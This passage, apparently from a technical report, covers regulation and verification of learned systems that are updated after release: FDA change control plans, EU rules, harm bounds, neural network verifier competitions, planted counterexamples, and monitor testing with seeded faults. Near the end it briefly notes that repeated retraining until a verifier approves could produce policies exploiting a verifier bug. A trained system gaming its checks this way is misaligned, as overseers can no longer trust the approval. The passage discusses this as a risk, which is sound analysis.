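A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, warns in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The last column of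 the robot's table offers some protection, because there the company commits in advance to what will count against its claim. An outside reviewer who tries to refute the case would offer more protection.

### Permission for future changes

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorize such changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs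 from its authorized plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

The plan begins with a short list of specific changes. Typical ones are retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The manufacturer has to say whether people or software will make each change, whether every device will get the same version, and how often updates will come.

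Next comes a test protocol for each change, which covers four matters:

- **Data:** how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test set away from the developers
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining
- **Performance:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, fixed beforehand
- **Release:** how the manufacturer will install the update, inform users and monitor the results

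The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version just before it, which guards against a gradual decline across updates. If an update fails testing and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable after, say, a corrupted file, but every repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

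The third part is an impact assessment. In it, the manufacturer:

1. compares the device with each change made separately to the unmodified device
2. describes the benefits and risks of each change, including bias
3. explains how the tests will keep the device safe and effective
4. considers how one change affects another
5. describes the effect of all the changes together

The last two steps address the kind of combined effect that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

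Changes outside the plan usually need a new submission. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The manufacturer then finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. It can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contains no test for predictions. In another example, a manufacturer makes a permitted change to ventilator software but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

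According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the reissued guidance, the device must keep its intended use, and most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission.

### Contour ProtégéAI+

Before radiation therapy, medical staff outline the organs on a patient's scan to plan the dose around them. Contour ProtégéAI+, made by GE HealthCare's subsidiary MIM Software, draws these outlines automatically, and a trained professional reviews and corrects them. FDA (2026) cleared version 2.0 and its change plan on March 27. Ben Newton, GE HealthCare's head of oncology, said that the plan "allows us to iterate more quickly" (GE HealthCare, 2026).

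The plan permits five changes:

- adding models for CT or MR scans
- adding models for cone-beam CT scans from three named Elekta treatment machines
- retraining on better data
- retraining with a network design that the FDA has already cleared
- using released CT models on scans from those Elekta machines

For every change, MIM tests each organ's outline in three ways and may include the organ if it passes at least two. One test requires the average distance between the software's outline and the experts' to be below 3 millimeters. Another uses the *Dice score*, which measures how far two shapes $A$ and $B$ overlap:

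$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If both outlines enclose 10 cubic centimeters and share 8 of them, the score is 0.8. An organ new to the software needs a score of at least 0.5 if it is small, 0.65 if medium-sized and 0.8 if large. For organs already included, MIM bases the threshold on its published results. In the remaining test, users rate the outlines from 1 to 5, and the average must be at least 3. A rating of 3 means that correcting the outline takes less time than drawing a new one.

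When MIM retrains a model or applies it to the Elekta scans, the new outlines must also be statistically no worse than those of the latest release on the distance and Dice tests. MIM checks performance in groups defined by age, sex, scanner and other factors. It also measures how much of the outlines a person would have to redraw across the whole model.

These commitments are precise enough for an outsider to tell whether MIM had kept them, but they are looser than they first appear. The optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, passed on distance and overlap, so version 2.0 includes it even though users gave its outlines an average of only 2.6. The public summary describes comparisons only with the latest release, not with the original. In the tests for version 2.0, MIM accepted a drop of less than 0.1 in the Dice score, after allowing for sampling error. If updates had the same margin,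 the bladder's score could fall from 0.91 to 0.82 and then to 0.73. The threshold based on past results should catch such a decline, but an organ can fail the overlap test and still pass the other two.

The evidence is also limited. MIM tested version 2.0 on 189 images from seven institutions, all in the United States, and the images for the brain model came from one of them. MIM reported acceptable performance in patient subgroups for every structure with at least three samples, but three samples provide little evidence about a subgroup.

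MIM would need a new submission before its software could outline tumors, because the cleared use excludes lesions. When MIM updates the software, it sends customers the release notes, and each hospital decides whether to install the new version. The plan therefore suits a product updated in checked batches, with a person reviewing every result.

The public summary contains no impact assessment, so hospitals can't examine MIM's reasoning about how the five changes might interact. Many other manufacturers publish something on this. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found an impact assessment noted in 72% of authorized plans. They also found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had a plan.

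Devices that learn continuously fit the system less well. The FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically. In *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), the law firm King & Spalding objects that manufacturers must still verify and validate the entire device for each change. It calls this a significant barrier unless manufacturers find a way to meet the requirements, probably through automation. Some methods for verifying updates could help, because the FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates, and a proven safe region of parameter values is one such boundary.

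### European rules and rules for vehicles

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, though the Act sets no numerical limit on this risk. A robot's outputs influence its inputs in this way when it learns from drivers it has forced to slow down.

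These provisions don't yet apply in practice. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 43 is in section 5, which the amendment didn't postpone, but section 1 contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 43(4) can hardly apply to anything before the same dates. Machinery, which might include the delivery robot, is a special case, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

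European aviation guidance is stricter about learning in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that stay frozen after approval. An airline could still get a retrained model, but it would have to be approved as a new version.

Many countries apply UN Regulation No. 156 to road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates and to assess, before each update, whether it affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. The United States requires no such approval before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator relies largely on recalls.

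| Rules | What they demand | Role of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | A process | The manufacturer proposes pass marks, and the FDA reviews them |
| EU AI Act | A process | Providers declare accuracy, but the Act sets no level |
| European aviation guidance | A process and a measured bound | Applicants bound the loss of performance on new data |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | A process | None for how safely the vehicle drives |
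| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022) | A process, with a suggested bound | About one death in 10 million hours of operation |

None of them requires a mathematical proof that the learned system behaves safely. The 2022 regulation comes closest to setting a limit on harm, at one death per 10 million hours, but manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's entire driverless record up to June 2026 is about 11 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

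### Should a harm bound be the standard?

Some researchers want regulators to require more than a process. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers of high-risk AI provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee would rest on an explicit model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how well the system meets the specification, so outsiders could examine each part. Thomas and colleagues make a related case for their Seldonian algorithms.

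A bound also gives insurers the estimate of risk they need to set premiums. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should pay for the risks they create, partly through strict liability and compulsory insurance. Suppose a robot collision costs $1 million on average. If the insurer accepts the company's safety case, the expected cost is at most 10 cents per crossing. If it relies only on the log, then even after a year without collisions it can rule out only rates above 1 in 80,000, so the expected cost could be as high as $12.50 per crossing. That difference would give the company a strong financial reason to produce better evidence.

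Critics reply that a single rate can hide who gets hurt. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that it isn't enough for driverless cars to cause less harm on average. A car that protects its passengers but shifts risk onto pedestrians could still be unacceptable. Similarly, suppose 5% of the robot's crossings are beside a school, where it forces hard braking 10 times per 1,000 crossings, compared with 0.5 times elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.975, so the company meets its limit of 1.0 even though the rate beside the school is ten times that.

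A regulator could require a separate bound for the school, but this would need much more data. The fleet makes 1,000 crossings a month there, so the company would need three months without any hard braking to show that it met the limit, and it would have replaced the policy three times by then.

The other objection is that the developer chooses what to count. Suppose 30 drivers a month brake at more than 3 meters per second squared for the robot, and 12 of them at more than 5. The company breaks its limit if it uses the lower threshold, which gives a rate of 1.5 per 1,000 crossings, but passes if it uses the higher one, which gives 0.6. Supporters can answer that people can at least challenge a written threshold, whereas a company that promises only to follow a careful process may never have to say how much harm it considers acceptable. That is a good answer for assumptions that appear in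 the documents, but it doesn't help with causes of harm that nobody listed, like those in the last row of the robot's safety case.

Both objections are about who sets the terms, and a regulator could answer much of them by defining the harm, the groups and the conditions itself. It would still have too little data. If it required every operator to show from real crossings alone that it meets the collision limit, Starship's fleet could make the necessary 30 million crossings in 240 days, provided its policy didn't change during that time. The invented company's fleet is far too small to do this, so the standard would exclude small operators however safe their robots were.

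## How verification methods are themselves tested

A regulator or insurer that accepts a proof or a harm bound also has to trust the program or formula that produced it. Verifiers are complicated software and have bugs, and a 95% bound can fail more than 5% of the time if its assumptions don't hold. Researchers test verifiers and bounds on problems whose answers they already know.

### What to ask of a method

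A verification method must first be sound. For a statistical bound, this means failing no more often than its confidence level allows. A sound method is of little use unless it is also *tight*, meaning that a tool settles most questions and a bound lies close to the true value. For example, a formula that always put the robot's hard-braking rate "below 100%" would never fail but would be useless.

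The robot company would also want to know how large a system the method can handle, how much computing time and how many real crossings it needs, and how much needless waiting it causes. The company has to be able to check the method's assumptions. For example, it can look up the probabilities with which its policy chose each action, but it can't look up how drivers will behave next month. And because the policy changes every month, a result must either still hold after an update or be easy to renew.

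### The 2026 competition between proof tools

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared proof tools every year since 2020. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on a main track of 3,373 questions and an extended track of 245. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The teams chose among three types of rented computer that cost the same, so nobody could win by spending more on hardware.

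A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and no answer earns nothing. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Otherwise, a benchmark with 1,080 questions would far outweigh one with 12. These are some of the results from the main track:

| Place | Tool | Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
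| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The 13 tools gave 1,135 wrong answers in total. Most came from Agate, whose developer had introduced a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample is a false alarm, which is much less dangerous than a false proof, but the competition penalizes both equally.

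On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 89% of the questions correctly but scored zero because of the penalties for its 86 wrong answers. Without the penalties, it would have finished third. Even so, 150 points per wrong answer is mild by the standards of safety engineering, because a guess still gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times in 16. One entrant, SobolBox, takes a similar approach to guessing. It searches for a network's most extreme outputs and declares the property true if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer acknowledges that this isn't sound.

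The competition's organizers use a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, to see how many questions are easy, and it answered 46% of all the questions. The teams also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track and choose their own tools' settings. A company that used one of the teams' tools on its own networks should therefore expect worse results than the tool got in the competition.

The same tool won in 2025, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The scores can't be used to measure progress from year to year, because they are relative to the best tool and the benchmarks change. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

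The organizers also tightened the rule for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so a tool could submit an input just outside the permitted range. For example, the small network from earlier, whose output $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, satisfies $y \le 1$ for all $x$ between −1 and 1. One tool could have proved this property while another refuted it with an input such as 1.00005, and both would have counted as correct.

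The input must now lie exactly within the range. The organizers run the network on it and allow a tolerance of 0.0001 only on the output. At $x=1$, the output falls short of violating the property by less than 0.0001, so a tool that submitted this input would still get its points. But the organizers no longer use such a borderline case to penalize a tool that proved the property.

### Planting counterexamples

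A valid counterexample shows that a property is false, but if one tool reports a proof and the others find no counterexample, the organizers can't tell whether the proof is right. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 involving a benchmark of vision transformers. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved all the properties, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound.

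Some benchmarks avoid this problem by building networks from logic puzzles with known solutions. Zhou and colleagues instead trained networks with hidden counterexamples:

1. Choose an input at random, along with a range of small changes to it that shouldn't alter its label.
2. Choose a point near the edge of that range to be the counterexample.
3. Train the network to label that point wrongly, by a very small margin, and to label the rest of the range correctly.
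4. Search for counterexamples with much stronger attacks than those used in training, and discard any question where they succeed.

The last step matters because verifiers usually try a quick search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. If that search succeeded, the proof method would go untested. In total, 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks survived. The benchmark also includes ordinary questions, so a developer can't do well by always answering "violated".

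Zhou and colleagues found false proofs from three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two use the same software library, which mishandled layers that average blocks of numbers if the blocks overlapped or had gaps between them. On one network with such a layer, both tools reported nine false properties as proved, so comparing their results would not have exposed the error. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou reported 19 of 20 false properties of two small transformers as proved. Its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimization program, but nobody has established the cause.

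PyRAT made no false claims in this test, but it also gave no definite answer to any question with a planted counterexample, so the result is only weak evidence that it is sound. The 2026 competition included a 60-question version of the benchmark, on which NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer in the main track, although its own team had proposed the benchmark.

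### Exact arithmetic and deployed code

Most verifiers prove properties of a network as a mathematical function, but a robot runs code that rounds its results. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a simple example. The function

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x)=\frac{x}{|x|+1}$$

never decreases as $x$ increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, it is 0.9375 at $x=15$ and about 0.93749994 at $x=15.00000286$. A proof that the function never decreases is correct for the formula and wrong for the code.

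Such tiny differences rarely change the answer for ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier competition into C code, together with 208 properties that the originals violated. They reproduced the violation in all but two cases.

Engineers could avoid the gap by verifying the code itself, but current tools for that are weak. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, allowing 15 minutes for each piece. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. Almost all the incorrect answers were false alarms, although one tool reported ten faulty programs as safe. The tools mostly solved single layers and functions. They solved an average of 3% of the cases in the largest group of complete networks, which controlled simulated vehicles and similar systems.

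The gap between a network's mathematical formula and the program that runs it is more dangerous if someone exploits it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on the precision of the computer's arithmetic or the order in which it adds numbers. They tested eight verifiers, and all eight certified networks that could misbehave in some deployments. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because it would still be analyzing the formula instead of the deployed program. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to follow the program's precision, rounding and order of operations, which is practical only if these never vary.

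The robot company can avoid the problem if its policy receives only two 16-bit numbers. It can then run the compiled program on the robot's own chip for all 4.3 billion possible inputs, provided that the chip always adds numbers in the same order.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Verifiers are too large and heavily optimized for anyone to prove them correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier writes out its proof and a much simpler program checks it, so people have to trust only the checker.

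For the small network, the proof that $y \le 1$ would start by assuming the opposite, $y > 1$, and split the inputs into two cases. When $x$ is at least 0, the network gives $y = x$. But $y > 1$ and $1 \ge x$ imply $y > x$, which is a contradiction. When $x$ is negative, the network gives $y = -x$, and the same argument works with $1 \ge -x$. In a larger network, each case comes with a list of inequalities and a multiplier for each, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. The checker only has to multiply and add, although finding the multipliers may take hours.

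*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format, so that a separate program, Carcara, can check them with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs passed. The verifier gave one unsound result in the tests, and its proof showed which steps could have caused the error. With a proof like this, it doesn't matter whether an experienced team or a coding agent wrote the verifier.

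The checker doesn't cover the step where PICID simplifies each problem before it starts, and Isac and colleagues say that this step needs separate analysis. Nobody has formally verified Carcara. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a checker with formal guarantees, but that checker doesn't support some basic optimizations, so it works only for small networks.

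Proofs can also be enormous, because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). A method that always gives short proofs may not exist, and finding one would settle a major open question in computer science (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes shrinking proofs by deleting intermediate results that the final contradiction doesn't use. It also notes that verifiers assume an ideal implementation of the network, so even a checked proof may not hold for the code that runs.

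VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

### Counting how often a bound fails

Researchers test a statistical upper bound on the harm rate by simulating many logs with a known harm rate and calculating the bound from each one. The share of logs in which the bound is at or above the true rate is its *coverage*.

Suppose the robot's true hard-braking rate is 1.0 per 1,000 crossings, and an engineer simulates 1,000 logs of 5,000 crossings each. A 95% upper bound should fail in at most about 50 of them. Three common formulas would give these results:

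| Formula | Expected failures in 1,000 logs | Bound from a log with 5 hard brakings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 125 | 1.7 per 1,000 |
| Exact calculation | 40 | 2.1 per 1,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0 | 18 per 1,000 |

The normal approximation gives the lowest bound but fails more than twice as often as it should. Hoeffding's inequality never fails here, but its bound is too loose to be useful. A test therefore has to report tightness along with coverage. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by listing the average width of each interval next to its coverage.

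*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports a larger test of off-policy evaluation. It compares exact answers with 12,960 intervals, each meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals from the *direct method*, which trains a model to predict outcomes and averages its predictions, contained it 89% of the time. Combining such a model with reweighting raised this to 95%. Reweighting alone was close to 95% where the weights were reliable but fell to 89% in one setting with unreliable weights, which a check had flagged.

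*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) shows the same weakness in the direct method with click records from a fashion website. The true click rate was 0.420%, but the direct method's interval ran from 0.438% to 0.474%. The intervals from reweighting were about 20 times as wide and contained the true rate. This case is weak evidence by itself, because if the "true" rate comes from the same sample of about 10,000 displays, it depends on roughly 42 clicks and could easily be off by more than its distance from the direct method's interval. But the direct method also missed the true value on two standard classification data sets, again with the narrowest interval.

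### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

A coverage test can make a bound look more reliable than it is if the simulated logs satisfy every assumption behind the bound. Engineers can break the assumptions deliberately and measure the effect. For example, the exact calculation assumes that crossings are independent. Suppose hard brakings instead come in groups of five, because several robots meet the same roadworks, while the average rate stays at 1.0 per 1,000. About 37% of the logs then contain no hard braking, and the exact bound from such a log is 0.6 per 1,000. This is below the true rate, so the bound's failure rate rises from 4% to 37%.

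*PERRY* (2025) tests what happens when the recorded probabilities of the old policy's actions are slightly wrong. In an inventory problem, coverage fell from 98% to 80% as the errors grew. The test used only 50 runs for each size of error, so chance could explain the first drop, from 98% to 92%, but is unlikely to explain the fall to 80%. Unlogged overrides by remote operators would cause the same problem for the robot company.

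*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) examines benchmarks for treatment policies learned from hospital records. When the records lack some actions, such a benchmark can report a range for each policy's value instead of a single number. In two simulated environments, the ranges contained the true value only 76.4% and 49.3% of the time. The main cause was ordinary sampling error, because the ranges allowed only for missing actions. When the test used the true effects of the recorded actions, the ranges contained the true value 97.7% of the time.

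These errors could lead a developer to choose the wrong policy. In one test, five learning methods scored higher on the benchmark than a sixth, but all five produced worse policies. Ranges that properly allowed for sampling error always contained the true value, but with 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays, they covered 94% of all possible values in one environment and 100% in the other. They were therefore too wide to show that any policy was better than another.

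The same work also tested the effect of missing variables. With complete records, 7.5% of the benchmark's definite claims that one policy beat another were wrong. When the records left out whether patients had diabetes, the share rose to 43.7%. Leaving out blood glucose as well lowered it to 9.8%. A developer therefore can't judge the damage from how much information is missing.

### Scoring simulators and monitors

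A company can test a simulator by recording its predictions before each release and comparing them with what happens afterward. Suppose the robot's simulator predicts 8 hard brakings for July's policy, and July's log shows 20. If the prediction were right, 20 or more would occur in only about one month in 4,000, so the simulator is almost certainly wrong about that policy.

Each monthly update is a new test of the same simulator, so updates help here even though they weaken most other evidence. If the simulator gives a range that should contain the real figure 90% of the time, about 11 of the 12 ranges in a year should contain it. If only 7 did, that would be strong evidence that the simulator was overconfident, since a reliable one would do that badly in about one year in 230.

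This record is biased, because the company releases only the candidates that did well in simulation. Some of them did well by luck, so real results will tend to be worse than predicted. The company also can't find out whether the rejected candidates would have been safe unless it tests some of them on a closed track. Collisions are too rare to score this way.

*Seeded faults* are problems that engineers introduce deliberately to see whether a test or monitor catches them. Examples include the counterexamples planted in verifiers' benchmarks and the altered robot demonstrations that a world model misclassified as successes. For the delivery robot, engineers could delete cars from recorded camera images and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor must catch all of 300 cases for the company to show that the miss rate is below 1%, and seeding can supply those cases.

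A detection rate measured on seeded faults applies only to faults like them. Suppose engineers put 50 faults into a policy, and their tests find 40 of them along with 8 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the tests find 80% of both, so there are about 10 real faults and about 2 remain. But engineers tend to seed the faults they can think of, and their tests look for the same ones, so real faults are probably harder to find and more than 2 may remain. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by discarding every planted counterexample that a strong search could find.

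### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods for verifying an updated policy:

| Method | What can make it wrong | Tightness | Size of system | Main cost | Can the company check the assumptions? | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about one version | Verifier bugs, rounding, a wrong model of traffic | Exact if the tool finishes | Small networks, or larger ones for simple questions | Seconds to days of computing | Partly | Must be redone, sometimes reusing earlier work |
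| Safe region | The same, plus hazards nobody listed | Loose in deep networks | Small networks or a single layer | Blocked improvements | Partly | Holds inside the region |
| Simulation corrected with real trials | Unrepresentative real trials | Good only if the simulator predicts individual failures | Any | Thousands of real trials | Mostly, for common harms | Needs new real trials |
| Harm bound from an old log | Untried actions, hidden causes, changed conditions | Loose for rare harms | Any, but few decisions in a row | Very long logs | Partly; hidden causes leave no trace | Needs a new calculation, and often more data |
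| Runtime guard | A wrong model or a faulty sensor | Blocks some harmless actions | Any policy, with a small guard | Needless waiting | Partly, with monitors | Holds if the guard and its sensors stay the same |
| Running monitor | Late or unrecorded outcomes | Slow to detect small increases | Any | Harm before the alarm | Mostly, by auditing outcomes | Starts again |

Only safe regions and guards give a result that carries over to the next version without new work. Both depend on a model that engineers chose in advance, and neither measures how much harm the robot causes. The methods that measure harm need new data or a new calculation for each version.

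### Few tests cover a series of updates

Most of these tests use a system that doesn't change. VNN-COMP uses only fixed networks, and an off-policy benchmark typically compares candidates using a single log. Tests of incremental verification used altered networks rather than a series of networks retrained on deployment logs. The main exceptions are the simulations of approval rules for medical software and self-improving agents, which ran over many rounds. These simulations tested the rules for accepting an update, but not the verifiers or simulators that a company might use to produce the evidence.

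VNN-COMP's new specification format lets a question refer to more than one network, so an engineer could check whether the July version of a policy waits in every situation where the June version did.

Repeated use can also make a verifier's rare errors common, as it does with release tests. If the company keeps retraining until the verifier approves a policy, training could even learn to produce policies that trigger a particular bug in the verifier. A benchmark that uses each question only once wouldn't reveal this.

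The methods can also interfere with each other. A guard that replaces dangerous actions makes the log look safer, and the company may then use that log to train the next policy and estimate its harm rate. Separate tests of the guard, the training method and the harm bound could all pass without revealing the problem.

Verifiers change over time too. Manino and colleagues ran their benchmark on versions of one code verifier, ESBMC, going back to 2018, and found that its performance improved overall but sometimes fell from one version to the next. The robot company would therefore need to test its verifier again whenever it installed a new version, even if the policy had not changed.
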